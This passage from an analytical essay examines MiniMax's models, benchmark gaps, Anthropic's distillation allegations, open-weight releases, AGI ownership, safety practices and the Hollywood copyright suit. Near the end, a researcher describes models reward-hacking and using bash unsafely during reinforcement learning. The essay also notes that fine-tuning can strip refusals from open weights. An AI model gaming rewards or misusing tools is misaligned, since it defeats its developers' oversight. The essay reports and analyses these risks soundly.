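The active share has fallen to 2.4%, but the number of active parameters has risen almost sevenfold since M2. Outside the attention mechanism, M4 therefore does far more computing per token than M2 did. Yan acknowledged on 6 December that some users find M4 too expensive. According to 陈, Yan promised them a better harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. He said it would make frontier models cheaper to run and that MiniMax would soon release it as open source.

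### Why M3 failed

Yan said that day that MiniMax had done M3 "very badly". He blamed the way the company was organised, with only one department working on language models. He said the whole company had spent the five months before the speech pursuing a single goal, to push the frontier of intelligence. Over the year, MiniMax rebuilt 80% of its infrastructure, including its computing clusters, its storage and the sandboxes in which agents practise. Specialists in other fields, who used to supply data and tests, began to help improve the models themselves. MiniMax trained 28 specialist models for different fields and merged them into M4. M4's reinforcement learning used a fifth as much computing as its pre-training.

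The reorganisation probably helped, but it cannot explain everything. M4 has more than six times as many parameters as M3, so MiniMax did not close the gap through efficiency alone. Yan says MiniMax began designing M4 a year before releasing it, and so about six months before M3 came out. Sparse attention probably did not cause M3's failure, because M4 relies on it even more. Yan's score of 50 points for M4 is hard to interpret because he did not explain the scale, but it suggests that he expects much more from the same approach.

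### The last 5%

In December 2025 Yan told Burns that China's best models had reached about 95% of the performance of the best American ones at a tenth of the cost. When Burns asked again in 2026, Yan gave no new percentage but said that the two countries' models had improved at about the same speed for three years, and that the last 5% might be much harder than the first 95%.

His 95% was reasonable for its time. On the Artificial Analysis index, which combines results from many tests, M2 scored 61 at its release, against 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 69 for GPT-5. That put M2 at 97% of Sonnet 4.5's score and 88% of GPT-5's. A year later, on what was evidently a harder version of the index, the gap looked wider. 快科技's *开源AI第一 新版MiniMax M4.1已在路上* (2026) lists scores of 19 for M3, 47 for M4 and 59 for Claude Opus 5.5. M4 had 80% of Opus 5.5's score, and M3 only 32%.

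Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% in March 2026. It relied on Arena, where people compare two answers and vote for the better one. The leading American model had a rating of 1503 and the leading Chinese one 1464. But a percentage of an Arena rating means little, because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing any votes. The 39-point difference is more informative, because under the standard Elo formula it means that the American model would win about 56% of the votes between the two.

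The measures also cover different work. People can ask easy questions on Arena that both models answer well, while a hard test of agents shows which model is weaker. A model can also reach about 95% of the leader's score and still make twice as many errors, as it would if the best American model got 95% of tasks right and a Chinese model got 90%. The tasks the Chinese model still fails are likely to be the hardest ones, which is a good reason to believe Yan about the last 5%.

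### The distillation accusation

Training on a leading model's answers is a cheap way to approach its performance. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of doing this with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges to the three companies, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

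Distillation is an ordinary technique when a lab applies it to its own models. But Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says the labs used resellers to get access, breaking its terms of service. It alleges that MiniMax targeted Claude's agentic coding and tool use. Anthropic says it identified the company from technical data about the requests and checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. It also says when it released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

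These details are specific, but Anthropic did not publish the records that would let outsiders check them. Anthropic also competes with MiniMax and supports export controls on chips. In the same statement, it argues that rapid Chinese progress does not prove the controls have failed, because that progress depends "in significant part" on American models.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reports that sceptical commentators online pointed to accusations that Anthropic had overreached in its own data collection, for example by scraping Reddit. Lichtenberg also notes that Anthropic settled a lawsuit for $1.5 billion with authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. Anthropic may be hypocritical, but that doesn't change what MiniMax did. Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit against the three companies at that point.

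Neither Lichtenberg nor Lv and Zhang's *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations* quotes a reply from MiniMax. Others have defended the Chinese industry. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, formerly of a research institute at SenseTime, who called a similar accusation Anthropic made against Alibaba in June an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said distillation is common across the industry. China's Commerce Ministry has said that American accusations of industrial-scale distillation have no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Neither response addresses the 13 million exchanges.

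If Anthropic is right, it paid for part of the performance that Yan says China gets at a tenth of the cost. This would be another reason why the last 5% is hard, since a model that learns from Claude's answers will struggle to overtake Claude.

How much MiniMax could have gained is uncertain. If an exchange averaged 5,000 tokens, 13 million exchanges would total 65 billion tokens. That is only about 0.2% of the tokens MiniMax used to pre-train M2, but it would be a very large collection of examples for post-training. MiniMax also had other material. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes how MiniMax's agents turned code changes from the website GitHub into exercises with automatic tests, which a model can practise on without a teacher.

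Distillation could therefore explain some of the coding skill of MiniMax's models in early 2026, but could hardly explain their low inference costs. MiniMax could not have learned from Claude's answers how to build sparse attention or fit a model's cache onto SSDs. Lai and colleagues also published the code that runs their sparse attention.

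## Open models, ownership of AGI and safety

MiniMax gives away much of what its efficiency research produces. It began releasing open weights in January 2025 with MiniMax-01, three years after its founding, and has since published the weights of models for code, video and images. The company loses money and competitors can run these models too, but according to Scottish Mortgage, Yan told Burns that openness is "a catalyst" for innovation and for revenue.

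### Why Yan publishes weights

With around 500 employees, MiniMax can try only a few of the possible uses for its models. Yan expects outside developers to try the rest. He gave Burns the example of fal.ai's fast version of H3, which cost MiniMax nothing to develop. When Burns asked how MiniMax could compete with ByteDance and Alibaba, openness was part of his answer. 钛媒体's *下跌周期中的MinMax* points out that ByteDance keeps its video model, Seedance, closed. The fund for open-source developers that Yan announced in July 2026 follows the same reasoning. He promised the fund 1% of the company, worth about HK$550 million at November's share price.

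Open weights also suit businesses and governments that don't want their data to pass through somebody else's servers. They can run the model on their own machines and train it further for their own needs. A foreign bank or ministry then has one less objection to a Chinese supplier, but it still has to trust the model itself because it can't inspect the training data.

M4 will be much harder to run privately than MiniMax's earlier models. At one byte per parameter, its weights would take up 2.74 terabytes. A server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs holds 0.64 terabytes, so a customer would need at least five such servers to load the model. M2 takes up about 230 gigabytes and fits on one. Large organisations will therefore be able to run their own copy of M4 once MiniMax publishes the weights, but most developers will rent access from a hosting company of their choice.

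That choice could cost MiniMax money. Olive Song, a senior researcher at the company, said in an interview republished in The Cognitive Revolution's *Intelligence with Everyone* that "if the weights are open sourced, fewer people will use the API". She said the research team had always wanted to publish the weights anyway, because it believed it could build better models with the open-source community. Yan responds to the commercial worry by arguing that open models reach more people, some of whom become customers. Business customers supplied more than 80% of the August 2026 run rate, but MiniMax might have won many of them with a cheap closed model.

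### What developers have done with them

H3 is Yan's best evidence. He told Burns that developers had made about 300 new models from it in the two weeks after its release, and that it had been downloaded about 25 million times in the previous month. According to 凤凰网科技, he gave much larger numbers on 6 December: nearly 2,000 derived models, more than a hundred universities and laboratories using H3 for research, and 200 million downloads in two months, or 26 a second. The last two figures don't agree, since 26 downloads a second would come to about 137 million in two months.

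Even an accurate download count is a poor measure of the number of users, because one company's servers may download the same files many times. The derived models are better evidence, though some may be little more than compressed copies. A faster version like fal.ai's is worth more to MiniMax than many such copies.

Western developers quickly adopted the M series. Song told a conference in New York that M2 had the most downloads in its first week and climbed into the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models. M2.5 later took first place there, according to Nathan Labenz, who hosts *The Cognitive Revolution*. These rankings give Yan's commercial argument some support, because many developers used the models through a hosted service even though they could have downloaded them. But MiniMax made M2 free to use for a limited time after launch, so some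 of that early use brought in no money. Other companies can also host an open model and sell access to it without necessarily giving MiniMax a share.

The M series was popular, but Labenz said it couldn't quite match the top American models. Song herself said open models adapted less well than Claude to unfamiliar coding environments, where the tools and instructions differ from those in training.

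### How open the models are

MiniMax keeps some control over what it publishes. H3's licence restricts where people may use it, and a company whose product earns more than $20 million a year needs MiniMax's written permission. According to 钛媒体, MiniMax also kept back H3-Context-IR, the component that interprets complex mixes of text, images and other input, and offers it only as a hosted service, so developers who download H3 get less than paying customers. These terms make commercial sense because they stop a large competitor from building a business on H3 for nothing, but they partly conflict with the idea of intelligence that belongs to everybody.

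MiniMax can also release a model's weights after launching the model. It launched M3.1 Flash on 19 October 2026 and released the weights on 23 October, a date that TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026) confirms. It launched M4 on 3 December, and 爱范儿's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026) reports that the company promised the weights within weeks. On 4 December, MiniMax's public repository held a technical report and a notice that the weights were coming, but no licence. IT之家 reported on 5 December that Artificial Analysis was listing M4 as a closed model.

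A few weeks' delay makes MiniMax the only seller of M4 during that time. It could also make the release safer, because the company can see how people misuse M4 while it can still block them or change the model.

In 字母榜's Chinese version of the podcast, Yan says, "We intend to keep open-sourcing until AGI is achieved." The word "until" leaves it unclear whether MiniMax would also publish AGI itself. That is the most important case, because Yan says nobody should own AGI alone.

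He may not be free to decide, either. On 23 October MiniMax announced that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of some recent and future models with China's Commerce Ministry, under the country's technology export rules. If Beijing decided a model was too valuable to share, it could tighten those rules, and Yan's intentions would matter little.

### Who should own AGI

Yan told Burns that AGI is too important to belong to a single company, country or organisation, and that everyone who helps develop it should share in what it can do. In a speech at WAIC in July 2025, published by MiniMax, he had said that "if AGI is achieved, it won't come from one company alone" and that it "should belong to all of us".

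In the same speech he said that no single company would monopolise AI, and gave three reasons. Companies train models toward different goals, such as reliability, imagination or emotional intelligence, so different models will coexist. Advanced applications increasingly combine several specialised models, which makes it harder for any one model to dominate. Open models are also catching up quickly, though closed ones may still perform best.

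The argument about specialised models has become weaker over time. MiniMax trained 28 specialists for M4 and merged them into one model, and Yan eventually wants to combine his best language and video models in a single system. Even where an application uses many models, one company could supply them all. Differences in goals are a better reason to expect variety, but three or four rich companies could provide that variety while keeping everyone else dependent on them.

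The argument therefore depends mostly on open models. As long as they stay close behind the leading models, a company that raises its prices or cuts off a country will lose customers to them. Stanford's and Artificial Analysis's figures for 2026 differ on how close they are. If AI begins to speed up AI research substantially, the company with the best private model could also widen its lead, and open models from the year before would offer little protection against it.

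Yan's prediction also weakens the case for his promise. If no single organization will ever control AI, it matters little whether MiniMax publishes its weights. His case for openness is more persuasive if monopoly is a real danger that companies like his can help prevent. Even then, publishing weights only lets others use a model. MiniMax still chooses what to train and when to release it, and its shareholders receive the profits.

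### The case against release

A company that serves a closed model can watch for misuse, ban accounts and fix a weakness for every user at once. None of this works on a downloaded copy. If MiniMax discovered a year after release that a model could help a novice make a weapon, it could delete the files from its page, but existing copies would keep working.

Safeguards inside the model do not solve this. A model learns to refuse dangerous requests in post-training, and anyone with the weights can train it further on examples in which it complies. This takes far less computing than building the model did, because the model already has the knowledge and only has to stop refusing. The freedom to modify H3 that let fal.ai speed it up also lets others remove its restrictions.

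Closing every open model would not end misuse, though. People can get access to closed models through resellers and fraudulent accounts, as Anthropic says Chinese labs did with Claude.

One possible remedy is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. This should last longer than teaching a model to refuse, since an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. It is likely to work less well for hacking, because a model that is good at programming may infer much of what was left out.

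MiniMax would also have a commercial reason not to remove such knowledge, since it presented M3.1 Flash as a model for coding, computer use and cybersecurity. A model that finds security flaws in software helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them.

Whether Yan is right to publish depends on whether spreading power widely lowers risk more than spreading dangerous capabilities raises it. Cybersecurity somewhat supports his case, because defenders can use the same models and software can be repaired. Biology would be a harder case, because the human body can't be patched like software. Yan's own test for AGI makes the problem more pressing, because an AI that can develop new scientific theories could probably also help design weapons. A policy of publishing until that point would include the models that come just before it.

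If Yan succeeds, open release would also become riskier. When open models trail closed ones by several months, governments and software companies have that long to find out what the new capabilities can do and prepare. They would lose that time if MiniMax reached the frontier and published at once. Competition between several closed labs might prevent a monopoly without removing the delay, but it would leave poorer countries and small developers dependent on those labs. A company can still publish a model it has held back, but it cannot take back one it published too early. This is a reason to decide model by model, but Yan's promise, as 字母榜 reports it, has no exception for a model that proves dangerous.

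### What Yan and MiniMax say about safety

Yan's 2025 WAIC speech was about who would have access to AI and at what price. He addressed the danger of monopoly, but not misuse or loss of control.

Yan could have raised such matters with the government on 19 January 2026, at a meeting where Premier Li Qiang invited comments on the draft of China's next five-year plan. He was the second founder of a company building general models to speak at such a meeting, after DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, according to Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China's Premier*. The official account summarises all the speakers together and reports only comments about the economy, so it does not show whether Yan mentioned AI safety.

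Song said that during reinforcement learning, a model "tries its best to hack a lot of things", meaning it looks for ways to earn the reward without doing the task as intended. It also uses bash, a program for running typed commands, in ways that MiniMax's developers consider unsafe. The researchers watch these runs with the developers and then train the model to behave as the developers expect. She called this kind of alignment a main focus of the M2 series, because a model must not do dangerous things just to reach its goal.

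Before a release, MiniMax tests the model on internal safety benchmarks. Song named two categories, "sensitive safety" and "alignment safety", without defining them. MiniMax runs the larger evaluations and does further alignment work in the last week or two before launch. That is a short time to find and fix a serious problem, and MiniMax was then releasing a new version every month to six weeks. Song did not say what result would stop a release.

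When the interviewer asked about models already in circulation, Song acknowledged that "people can do things with it that we can't control" and that she didn't know how to handle this fully. She pointed to laws and shared moral standards, though punishing misuse by law would not restore MiniMax's control over a model.

### Companion apps

MiniMax has far more control over Talkie and Xingye, because it runs both apps itself. The worry with these apps is that they may harm people who use them as intended. A companion that is always available and agreeable may comfort a lonely user, but it can also make other people seem demanding. Children are less able to judge these effects, and may find it harder to remember that they aren't talking to a person.

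Song, who does not work on these products, said that the company sees companionship as an important part of life with AI. She said that a model that "has emotions" and understands the user's shows a superior capability. Whether or not it has emotions, a model that reads feelings well can be better at comforting people and at keeping them in the app. MiniMax's consumer products, which also include Hailuo, brought in $42.6 million in the first half of 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. The company therefore still has a financial interest in how long people stay, although Yan said it does not optimise for monthly users.

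In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on humanlike AI that asked providers to warn users against excessive use, to step in when someone showed signs of dependence, and to give minors special protection. These duties would be much harder to enforce on an AI companion that someone had built from open weights and was running at home than on an app whose operator can see the conversations.

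### The Hollywood lawsuit

MiniMax's largest public dispute over responsibility concerns Hailuo. On 16 September 2025, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued the company in federal court in California. According to Bloomberg Government's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit*, they alleged that Hailuo gives users images and videos of characters such as Spider-Man, Darth Vader and Shrek. The studios also said MiniMax had ignored their letters asking it to stop.

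The studios say MiniMax infringed copyright by copying films to train the model, whatever the model later produced, and again each time Hailuo generated a protected character. They also accuse the company of encouraging users to infringe. According to Offit Kurman, a law firm, the studios pointed to MiniMax's advertisements, which featured their characters, and to sponsored tutorials on making clips such as "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park". This allegation makes it harder for MiniMax to blame the users.

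MLex's *MiniMax rejects Hollywood copyright claims as it pushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025) reports that MiniMax denied infringement in a listing document filed before its Hong Kong flotation. In April 2026 the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. According to AI Law Wiki's *News Disney v MiniMax Motions Dismiss 2026* (2026), they argued that an American court had no authority over them, that the training took place in China, that the studios had not properly registered copyright in the characters, and that the studios had generated the clips in the complaint themselves. American copyright law generally does not apply to copying done abroad, so the argument about training is a serious one, but it is weaker as a defence for videos delivered to users in the United States.

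Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. rejected the motions on 22 May 2026. He wrote that the studios "plausibly allege" widespread and intentional infringement, both by MiniMax and through its users, according to MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026). He also found that the court had jurisdiction. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) notes that the ruling covers the claims about both training and "near perfect likenesses" of the characters. At this stage a judge asks only whether the allegations would amount to infringement if true, so MiniMax has not lost the case but must defend it.

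The studios want either MiniMax's profits from the alleged infringement plus compensation for their losses, or damages of up to $150,000 per work. zhangxinyue (2025) put the possible total at hundreds of millions of dollars. At the maximum rate, damages would reach $200 million only if more than 1,300 works were involved. MiniMax could pay $200 million from the $1.32 billion it held in June 2026, though that sum is more than twice its 2025 revenue.

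An injunction might do more harm, since it could shut Hailuo out of the United States until MiniMax rebuilt its models. The studios sued before H3 existed, but a similar order against an open video model would run into the problem Song described. MiniMax could retrain the version on its own servers, but people could still generate Spider-Man with copies they had already downloaded.
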